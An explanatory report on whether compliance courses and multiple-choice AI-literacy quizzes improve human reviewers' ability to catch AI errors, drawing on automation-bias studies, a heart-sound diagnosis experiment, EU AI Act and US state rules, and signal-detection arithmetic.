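# Compliance training for human reviewers of AI systems: do courses and knowledge tests improve their decisions?

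## What human reviewers of AI systems do and how they miss errors

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to hire, how to treat a patient or who receives a benefit, and many assign a reviewer to check the system's recommendations. A reviewer, whom researchers often call an "overseer", can accept, change or reject an AI output. Compliance training is training that an organisation gives mainly to meet a legal or internal duty, usually through a short online course with a completion record. Few studies have tested whether such courses help reviewers catch an AI system's errors or its discrimination between groups, so much of the evidence comes from related kinds of work.

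### A recruiter and a match score

Recruiters who use hiring software are a simple example of human reviewers. Eightfold (2025), which sells recruiting software, describes a model that compares a job description with a candidate's résumé and produces a match score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. An employer can use the scores to rank the candidates for a vacancy. The recruiter sees the score beside each name and can hover over it for a breakdown by skills, past work and job titles. Recruiters don't have to follow the scores. They can open the profiles in any order and, in the company's words, "can hire anyone they choose".

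Suppose the model gives a 2 to a nurse whose résumé shows the right experience under an unfamiliar job title, which puts the nurse near the bottom of a long list. To correct the mistake, the recruiter has to open the profile despite the score, compare the experience with the job and shortlist the nurse. A recruiter who stops after the first thirty names rejects the nurse without opening the profile, and the employer never learns that the score was wrong. Applicants often cannot tell either. Kulp (2026), in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft*, reported on a lawsuit that accuses Eightfold of compiling secretive reports on candidates, which the company disputes.

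Recruiters work quickly through lists of AI-recommended candidates. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters can consult such a list before running their own searches. For the average vacancy, a recruiter viewed about 106 CVs, clicked on 24 and contacted 23. The candidate lists were most even between men and women when recruiters first went through the AI's suggestions and then searched by hand. But recruiters chose which vacancies to handle that way, so differences between the vacancies may explain part of the result.

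AI can also influence a decision well before there is any score to check. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States. The interviewees believed they had the final say, while generative AI tools were drafting job requirements, writing interview rubrics and summarising conversations with candidates. A recruiter in that position checks the AI's suggestion against criteria that an AI also wrote. The interviews cannot show how many hiring decisions changed as a result.

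In the interdisciplinary framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They argue that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, on the reviewer's ability to identify them, and on whether the available interventions work. Training mostly affects the reviewer's ability. It does little to help a recruiter who has forty seconds per candidate or whose screen leaves out the information needed to spot the mistake.

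### What a compliance course contains

A typical course consists of slides and a short multiple-choice test. An unusually open example comes from Texas, where the Legislature's *An Act relating to artificial intelligence training programs*, in force since September 2025, requires many state and local employees to take AI training every year and employers to report the percentage who completed it. TMLIRP, a risk pool for Texas local governments, supplies one such course. Its slides, *Artificial Intelligence Awareness Training*, are subtitled "Annual Compliance Training". Its test, *2025/2026 Artificial Intelligence Training Program*, has ten questions with four options each. The correct answer to a question about AI accuracy is that AI may produce confident but incorrect information. Another question is about what employees should do if AI use begins to have negative impacts, and one of the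 options is "Input confidential data". The form has separate lines for the original and corrected test scores, and the answer key follows the questions in the same document. Employees never have to look at an AI output and decide whether it is right.

Commercial courses follow a similar pattern. Breach Secure Now, a training company, sells Texas employers an AI course of about 11 minutes with a ten-question test and a certificate for those who pass. Copilot Academy markets its *AI literacy course* as covering a duty under European law. The course ends with a 16-question exam that has a pass mark of 80%. Anyone who fails can retake it, and the provider offers the certificate to employers "as proof". Staff at TTUHSC, a Texas health sciences university, receive credit once they complete the course and its quiz. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers government agencies a 20-to-30-minute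 module in its *Guidance for staff training on AI* and tells the responsible officials to monitor completion rates.

Most of these courses are for all staff, only some of whom review AI outputs as their job. A recruiter may well take the same quiz as a colleague who uses a chatbot to edit emails.

Such a quiz is a knowledge test, which measures recall of facts, rules or concepts against a pass mark. A performance test would give the recruiter a set of applications, some with wrong scores, and count how many of the wrong ones the recruiter found. This kind of test is slower and more expensive to build because the examiner needs to know the right answers in advance. An employer that has only knowledge tests and completion records can show that its recruiters finished the course, but not that they now notice more often when the system wrongly scores an applicant like the nurse with the unfamiliar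 job title.

### Two kinds of error and two rates

One common reason reviewers fail is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to give an automated recommendation too much weight against other available information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, takes its formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, who described people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when the recruiter turns the nurse down because of the 2. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an applicant lacks a required licence, the software raises no warning, and the recruiter does not check.

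*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both omission and commission errors in an experiment where participants prescribed drugs with the help of safety alerts that were sometimes wrong or missing. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software, which means that having the alert system made people check less. Omission errors were somewhat more common than commission errors overall, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three task conditions.

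Some missed errors come from a lack of knowledge rather than from automation bias. A recruiter who does not know which licence a job requires will not notice when a candidate lacks it, with or without software. A course that teaches the requirement could prevent such misses without changing the recruiter's habit of relying on the software's score.

Researchers need two rates to count reviewers' results regardless of their cause. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer rejects. The catch rate alone doesn't measure skill, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review of the medical literature, reports that physicians frequently make false overrides, dismissing accurate AI suggestions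 in favour of their own first impressions.

Both rates feed into decision quality, meaning how often the final decision, after human review, is right and free of unjustified group differences. Take an invented case of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 900 |
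| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Selective | 60% | 5% | 915 |
| Selective, but more suspicious | 60% | 10% | 870 |

The last two reviewers catch the same number of errors, but one makes the final decisions more accurate than the AI's alone and the other makes them less accurate. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, the share of correct final decisions is (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *ec*. Review improves accuracy only when *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. If the AI is right nine times in ten, the catch rate must be more than nine times the false override rate. A course that only makes reviewers more suspicious can easily leave them below that ratio.

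The formula omits the second half of the definition, group differences. A recruiter might correct most of the wrongly low scores the model gave to men but few of those it gave to women, and the overall catch rate would not show the difference. Detecting it requires calculating both rates separately for each group over many decisions. It cannot be seen in a single case file, which is one reason Gaube and colleagues place the monitoring of group fairness at the level of aggregate data.

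### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A recent medical experiment shows how badly review can go even when the reviewers know the subject. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 13 November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart sound recordings each as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper describes the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students; another 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced.

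All participants read beforehand that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation. The researchers edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In those last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half had to classify the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs. Researchers call this cognitive forcing because it makes people work through the case before they can rely on the AI. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help.

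In the first block, participants gave the right final answer in 81.45% of cases, compared with 90% for the AI alone. By the formula above, they must have overridden between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct answers in that block, depending on how often they caught its one mistake. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, so the 58.33% of cases that participants answered correctly is also the share of errors they caught. Random guessing would have caught 50%.

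The group that judged first scored 52.08% in the last block, while the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 64.58%. With 24 people in each group and very large differences between individuals, the gap is a little under two standard errors, so it is only weak evidence that judging first does harm. It is safer to conclude that judging first did not help. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on errors that clinicians and AI models share, cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing also failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

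Participants who judged before seeing the AI's recommendation gave initial answers that were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, including on mismatched displays. Their accuracy fell only after they saw the recommendation. Because the AI was wrong every time in the last block, participants must have abandoned correct answers, which ignorance of heart sounds does not explain.

Few participants realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 reported the decline unprompted, and the number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants lost confidence in their own classifications sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves before the AI. If they are right, a training course that repeats a vendor's accuracy figure without saying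 how the system can fail might do some harm.

The experiment has clear limits. All participants saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed. It is also unusual for a system to drop to zero accuracy within 40 cases, and real malfunctions may be subtler. Hospital reviewers also work in noisier settings and have more to do than the participants did.

### Direct and indirect evidence

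The heart-sound trial is direct evidence that reviewers miss AI errors, but it did not test training. Participants received an explanation of the displays and a practice case they could repeat. Neither group took a course on oversight, and Schlicker and colleagues say that dedicated training still needs to be studied.

Direct evidence on training comes from studies in which reviewers of AI outputs receive some instruction and then judge outputs that the researchers know to be correct or incorrect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 that compared physicians who received erroneous advice from a language model with physicians who received error-free advice. Because all of them had AI training, the trial can show whether trained physicians still follow bad advice, but not how much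 worse they would have done without the training. To measure that, researchers have to train some reviewers and leave others untrained, preferably at random.

Indirect evidence comes from other people whom employers train to spot problems, such as office workers who take a yearly cybersecurity course. Employers can test these workers by sending them fake phishing emails and counting who clicks. TXCC's *FY 26-27 Training Program Certification Standards*, the Texas rules for such courses, strongly recommend these simulations but do not require them. Like AI reviewers, these workers take a short mandatory course and then go through long stretches in which nearly everything is fine. Their task differs because phishing emails come from strangers, whereas a wrong match score comes from a system that the employer bought and that is usually right.

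Older research on automation is closer to the reviewer's situation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That conclusion rests on studies of automated aids from 2010 and earlier, and training might still reduce a bias it cannot prevent. For example, a course would be worth having if it raised the share of AI errors a recruiter catches from 40% to 55% without leading the recruiter to override more correct recommendations, even though some bias would remain.

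## What the rules require and what counts as proof of training

Some laws on human review of AI require employers only to train staff, while others require reviewers to have enough competence, time or authority to change the outcome. The European Union's AI Act and the new rules in California and Colorado don't set a minimum share of AI errors that reviewers must catch. European regulators accept a record of the course as evidence that an employer has met the general duty to train staff.

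### The European duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. If an employer buys software that scores how well applicants match a job, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include some used in employment, education and access to public services. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

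Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other cognitive bias, including algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

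Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". Training is only one of these requirements. An employer that trains a recruiter but does not let them shortlist anyone with a low score has not given them authority. A recruiter with forty seconds per candidate arguably lacks support. The Act does not define "necessary" or prescribe a test of competence. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should read Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that competence would include an awareness of automation bias.

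Neither duty applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both from their original start date of 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervisory authorities.

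The high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new start date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using a scoring model from 2026 without Article 26(2) ever applying. Software companies often update their models, so whether the rules apply will depend largely on which updates regulators consider significant.

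The Omnibus did not rewrite Article 14 or Article 26. But for AI in regulated products, the Commission can now limit the requirements of several articles, including Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

### Article 4 after the Digital Omnibus

Article 4 applies to far more people because it covers staff who use any AI system. Its original version required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy", according to the European Commission's *AI Literacy* questions and answers. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The think tank interface pointed out that the Act never defined "sufficient", and that employers' courses concentrated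 on productivity, whereas the law was about risk.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have removed the duty and only required the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Parliament rejected the deletion in March 2026 and instead proposed a duty to "support" literacy, which the final text follows almost word for word.

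Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff. They must take into account people's experience and training, the context in which they use the system, and the people it affects. Under the new article, employers do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union said it made the change because the earlier duty burdened employers, particularly smaller ones, and because stakeholders reported that a stringent duty did not suit every organisation.

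An employer therefore does not breach Article 4 if an employee fails an AI quiz. If all its staff pass, it has done more than Article 4 requires, but the results do not show whether its reviewers meet Article 26(2). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reads the two provisions the same way. It says Article 4 requires no specific outcome and in practice means documenting training, while deployers of high-risk systems still have the more specific duty on competence.

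### What regulators accept as proof

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has published unusually concrete advice on the amended Article 4. Its *AI literacy* page recommends that organisations record the type, content and duration of their training and who took part. The regulator does not expect certificates, standardised courses or a set level of knowledge. In its view, these records allow an organisation to prove at any time that it complies. They can also help an organisation defend itself, because the regulator warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if harm results.

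The Bundesnetzagentur also recommends evaluating the training regularly, for instance to see whether it met its objectives, but doesn't specify a method. An employer could compare how often its recruiters catch the AI system's errors before and after a course, or ask participants whether they found the course useful. Either could be called an evaluation, but only the comparison would show whether review had improved.

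Guidance on the earlier, stricter version of Article 4 was hardly more demanding. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* reports that organisations did not need to issue certificates and could rely on internal records. SAIG, a company that advises on AI literacy, says the Commission did not require employers to formally test their employees' knowledge. But SAIG expects supervisors to want more documentation from a bank that uses AI to assess credit than from a firm that uses only a writing assistant.

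In the guidance, a passage published by Spain's AI agency, AESIA, comes closest to addressing whether training works. It warns that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions for use might be "ineffective and insufficient". That advice should steer employers towards better training, but they can follow it without measuring anyone's decisions.

Article 4 therefore does not require the certificates that course providers sell "as proof". Their value under Article 26(2) is less clear, since a certificate shows that a recruiter received training but is little evidence of competence, authority or support. The amended Act directs the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, and these could settle what evidence of competence deployers need.

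### Rules about who really made the decision

Some laws restrict how a decision is made, regardless of the reviewer's training. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the final decision had rested decisively on the automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even when a person had the power to decide otherwise and the provider and deployer have met their duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. On that reading, an employer whose well-trained recruiter always follows the score could still be making automated decisions.

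California's privacy regulations take a similar approach from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, and do not apply to a business whose process includes "human involvement". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A course can teach a recruiter what a match score of 2 means, but the business needs evidence from actual decisions to show that the recruiter also analysed the application.

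Colorado's law on automated decisions, which takes effect on the same day, goes further. The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules for it on 19 November 2026. If an employer looks at a tool's score or ranking before or during a decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the outcome, which brings the tool under the law. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the adopted text.

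An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Staney lists four kinds of evidence, none of which is a training record: an independent review of substantial information other than the AI's output, reasonable time to carry it out, subject expertise, and the authority to conduct it. In the rules' hiring example, a manager who examines work samples and interviews every candidate can probably rebut the presumption, given evidence of that review, but not one who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

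One item on the list is evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the AI's output. Such a decision shows independence but not accuracy. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who overrode 50 of the 1,000 at random would on average reverse 5 wrong recommendations and 45 right ones, reducing the number of right final decisions from 900 to 860. The employer could still cite those 50 decisions as evidence that its reviewer disagreed with the AI. The other items on the list limit this problem, because a reviewer who overrides at random has no independent analysis to show.

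Rejected applicants in Colorado can also request a human review, which the employer must complete within 45 days without help from AI. According to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, the August draft of the rules called for a reviewer trained on the tool and authorized to override it. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* explains that developers must give employers documentation on a system's known limitations and instructions for human review. That material could considerably improve a training course.

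The law may not cover some tools that influence hiring. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or draft information "for human review of administrative processing". Depending on how regulators interpret that phrase, the exclusion might apply to some of the generative AI tools that American recruiters use to summarise their conversations with candidates.

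It is also uncertain when Colorado's rules will have any effect. In early December 2026 they were not yet final, and a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI had suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers have 60 days to correct a violation.

The table compares these rules with the Texas training statute.

| Rule | Attendance or training | Knowledge | Performance on cases | Authority to overrule |
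|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Supporting measures in any format | No set level | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2), from December 2027 at the earliest | "Necessary" training | "Necessary" competence | No test prescribed | Required |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Not required | Not required | No test, but the output must not have been decisive | Not enough on its own |
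| California, from January 2027 | Not named | How to interpret and use the output | No test, but the reviewer must analyse each case | Required |
| Colorado, enforcement suspended | Training on the tool, in the August draft | Subject expertise | No test, but evidence of independent review | Required |
| Texas | Yearly course, with completion rates | Not part of the reported figure | Not part of the reported figure | Not required |

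California and Colorado both ask for evidence that someone examined the case. But a recruiter can examine every case thoroughly and still miss most of the AI's errors, so even this evidence does not show whether review works.

### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the AI Act's duty of awareness does not match the causes of automation bias. Psychologists have linked the bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, accountability, training and interface design. Providers control the interface and the instructions. Employers control the workload and the training, and they decide what happens to a recruiter who keeps disagreeing with the software. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as one of notification, which they could meet with a paragraph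 in the manual.

The Act mentions only awareness of automation bias, so it also gives providers little reason to look for other ways to reduce it. For example, a recruiter may rely less on the scores if their employer halves their caseload, even if they learn nothing more about the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that make the bias less likely, because the article itself demands that people can oversee the system effectively.

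A regulator would struggle to prove a violation of either version, because awareness is a mental state and a single decision rarely reveals whether automation bias influenced it. Suppose a recruiter turns down a nurse whom the software scored at 2. The recruiter may have relied on the score, or may have reached the same conclusion independently by reading the résumé. Only a pattern across many decisions could show which explanation is right. Re-enacting the review as an experiment would be slow and expensive, and regulators have no standard test for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers knew about the bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention.

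To call a decision biased, an expert also has to know what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system has missed the provider's target. The employer might still consider the selection fair, and with numbers this small, selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 100%. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios, so a reviewer who approved the list may have been wrong by the provider's standard but not under the law.

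This part of the argument is most convincing for fairness and judgements of merit, and weaker where someone can establish the right answer, as with a missing licence or a recorded heart sound. An employer can also mix seeded errors, which are cases known to be wrong, in with the real ones and count how many its reviewers catch. The count would measure how well the review process catches errors of that type, though not what the recruiter was thinking when the nurse was turned down. Measuring how well the process catches errors is closer to the effective oversight that Article 14 requires.

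The Act's focus on one bias could have another drawback. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers may protect themselves by designing systems that encourage people to overrule the output, for example by displaying doubts about its reliability. The deployer and the people affected would then suffer the consequences of false overrides.

The duty also does not cover every tool used in a sensitive area. A provider can assess for itself that its tool is not high-risk, for instance because the tool is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias may lead people to follow such a tool anyway. If the provider's assessment stands, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 protects the applicant.

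They mainly propose writing the current state of research into the technical standards for human oversight, so that providers, and ideally deployers, have to keep up with what reduces the bias. They suggest that the "gold standard" could be an empirical test of each oversight arrangement, but doubt that lawmakers would impose such an expensive measure on every high-risk system. They offer a checklist verified by psychologists as an alternative.

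### The case for asking only for records

A regulator's inspector can check the names, dates and course content in training records quickly, without knowing anything about nursing recruitment or cardiology, and can use the same method for a small clinic and a large bank. To check how well reviewers decide, the inspector would need cases with known answers for each type of decision. The cost would be hardest on small employers, and the burden on them was one of the European Union's reasons for softening Article 4.

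Business groups make a similar complaint about Colorado, where employers need evidence of how they reached individual decisions. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of the October draft were unworkable in practice. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. It also criticised the state for publishing no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, but its criticism included no estimate either, so the size of the burden remains unknown.

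A duty to achieve a result might be impossible to apply fairly, even with unlimited money. Suppose a law required a catch rate of at least 50%, and a recruiter caught 12 of 20 seeded errors. The observed rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so the test cannot establish whether the recruiter meets the standard. A larger test would narrow the interval but take more working time. Employers also could not rely on training to reach a fixed target, since even the medically trained participants in the heart-sound trial missed many of the AI's errors.

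These are good reasons not to fine an employer because one recruiter missed an error, but weaker reasons for leaving performance unmeasured. A regulator could require employers that use high-risk systems to test their reviewers on realistic cases and keep the results, without setting a pass mark. An inspector could read those results as easily as an attendance list and follow up where reviewers caught almost no errors. The AI Act already requires providers to document a system's accuracy for specific groups and its foreseeable unintended outcomes, so a provider could prepare one set of test cases for all its customers, and small employers might not have to build their own.

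## What a knowledge test measures and what it leaves out

An inspector who asked employers today how well their reviewers perform would mostly receive quiz results and completion rates. A measure of skill that combines the catch rate with the false override rate helps in judging how well those figures reflect performance.

### Review as signal detection

Signal detection theory is a statistical account of how people tell a signal from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how people review AI outputs. In the paper, the signal is an error, which means an inaccurate or unfair output.

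We can think of each AI output as raising some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. A match score of 2 looks odd for a nurse with ten years of experience but not for an applicant with no nursing qualification. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average than right ones, but some errors look fine and some correct outputs look strange. The reviewer's threshold is the level of suspicion above which they override an output. Sensitivity is the difference between the average suspicion raised by wrong outputs and by right ones.

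If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, the formula for sensitivity is:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2%) is about −2.05. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 overrides right and wrong outputs equally often, which is no better than chance. Lowering the threshold for overriding raises both rates and leaves d′ unchanged. A course can therefore raise the catch rate by making errors easier to recognise, which increases d′, or by making the reviewer act on weaker suspicions, which does not.

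Sensitivity also depends on what the reviewer can see. Gaube and colleagues describe overseers as collecting cues until they have enough evidence to justify intervening, and point out that monitoring gets worse when the cues are hidden, late or scattered across several systems. The same recruiter could therefore have a different d′ with different software.

Counting the unfair outputs that reviewers catch also requires choosing a standard of fairness, as Langer and colleagues note. For example, the same shortlist can be acceptable under only one of two standards, a provider's 80% target or EU discrimination law.

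### Three reviewers and a thousand cases

In a hypothetical example, an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and missing an error is as harmful as overriding a correct recommendation. Reviewer A has had no training. Reviewers B and C missed errors and overrode correct recommendations at the same rates as A before they took different courses.

| | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors missed | Correct outputs overridden | Wrong final decisions | d′ |
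|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | – | 50 | 0 | 50 | – |
| Reviewer A | 20% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 59 | 1.21 |
| Reviewer B | 40% | 8% | 30 | 76 | 106 | 1.15 |
| Reviewer C | 40% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 49 | 1.80 |

Both courses doubled the number of catches, but only C got better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. B became more suspicious without getting better at this, and B's d′ is slightly lower than A's. B now makes 106 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as the AI would have made alone. An employer that counts only catches would miss this and conclude that both courses doubled performance.

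Even C beats the AI by only one decision in a thousand. This AI is wrong half as often as the one in the earlier example, so to beat it, a reviewer's catch rate must be more than 19 times their false override rate, rather than more than nine times. C's is 20 times. This condition gets harder to meet as the AI gets more accurate.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, warn that a test which scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. They are designing a test of how well people work with AI, in which candidates must correct mistakes planted in a draft and leave alone true statements that look surprising. They work for the institute developing the test commercially, but the table above supports their point.

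### How much suspicion is enough

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula. If correct decisions have no value beyond avoiding these costs, it reduces to:

best threshold = (right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error)

In the example, the ratio is 950 ÷ 50, or 19, so the reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. The threshold is this high because there are so many more right outputs than wrong ones that most mildly suspicious outputs are right.

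At the best threshold, a reviewer with A's sensitivity would catch about 3% of the errors and override about 0.1% of the correct outputs. That leaves 49.4 wrong decisions on average, compared with 50 for the AI alone. Changing the threshold therefore can't make A's decisions much better than the AI's when both kinds of mistake count equally. With C's sensitivity, the best threshold leaves about 44 wrong decisions.

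In practice, the two kinds of mistake are seldom equally harmful. If a missed tumour is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary second scan, the total harm, measured in unnecessary scans, is 500 for the AI alone, 419 for A, 376 for B and 319 for C. At that ratio, B's course is worth having. A and B break even when a missed error is 5.7 times as harmful as a false override. A hospital could sensibly train people to be more suspicious while an employer facing different harms should not, and either would need to know both rates to decide.

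The right amount of suspicion also depends on the system. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that, in its signal detection model, a tendency to accept the AI's advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person and can reduce it when the person is more accurate. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) notes that an automated system has its own threshold, which may differ from the human's. A hiring tool that rejects only obvious mismatches makes different errors from one that rejects every doubtful applicant. General advice to be sceptical of AI, which is common in awareness courses, can't suit both tools.

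*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives some evidence on whether knowledge affects the threshold. In the experiment, 290 people in the United Kingdom judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some participants received a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation, and a control group had no AI.

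The groups differed significantly in their threshold, but not in overall accuracy or sensitivity. Participants who saw recommendations needed less evidence before declaring the theme present. The control group's threshold was 1.16 on the usual scale. A plain recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no detectable difference to their threshold.

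If the same holds for reviewers at work, a course that teaches them more about nursing or credit could help them detect errors without changing how an AI's recommendation shifts their threshold for calling something an error. The evidence is indirect because the participants were members of the public who each solved 20 word puzzles. Their threshold also concerned the theme itself, whereas a reviewer's concerns an error by the AI.

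### Passing by trying again

A knowledge test measures how many questions a person answers correctly, not d′ or the threshold. If people can retake the test, a pass is weak evidence even of how many questions they answer correctly.

Take a quiz like the Texas one, with ten questions and four options each, and set the pass mark at eight. Suppose an employee has a 70% chance of getting each question right. That would describe someone who knows the answer 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four options at random. The chance of passing at the first attempt is the chance of getting eight, nine or ten answers right:

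45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3² + 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

If attempts are independent, the chance of passing is 1 − 0.62³, or 76%, within three attempts and 91% within five. The table shows the same calculation for people who know less or more.

| Chance of answering each question correctly | Passes at first attempt | Passes within three | Passes within five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 16% | 25% |
| 60% | 17% | 42% | 60% |
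| 70% | 38% | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 93% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

In a workforce where half the employees are at 60% and half at 90%, about 85% of those who pass on the first attempt belong to the better-informed half. Among those who pass within five attempts, the figure is about 63%. If everyone continues until they pass, it is 50%, the same as before the test, so passing no longer indicates who knows more. The employer can report a 100% pass rate but can't use it to choose between A, B and C.

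People can still pass a longer test by retaking it, but they are likely to need more attempts. Copilot Academy's exam has 16 questions and a pass mark of 80%, so candidates need 13 correct answers. Someone with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly would pass about 25% of the time on the first attempt and 76% of the time within five attempts.

Real attempts are not independent. If the questions stay the same and employees receive no feedback, someone with a firm misconception will keep choosing the same wrong answer, so retakes help less than the table indicates. With feedback, they help more. An employee who learns which answers were wrong, and remembers them, can eliminate one option for each question they missed. With four options, even someone who knew nothing at the start will get a perfect score by the fourth attempt. If the feedback includes the correct answers, two attempts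 are enough. The Texas quiz prints its answer key after the questions, so an employee might need only one attempt.

Guessing also makes each question less informative. Peh and colleagues explain that, in the standard statistical model of test answers, a question that people can guess correctly a quarter of the time provides only 60% as much information about a person whose ability matches its difficulty as one that nobody could guess. On that basis, an employer learns about as much from ten four-option questions as from six that nobody could guess. The loss is often smaller in practice, because people who don't know the answer are drawn to plausible wrong options.

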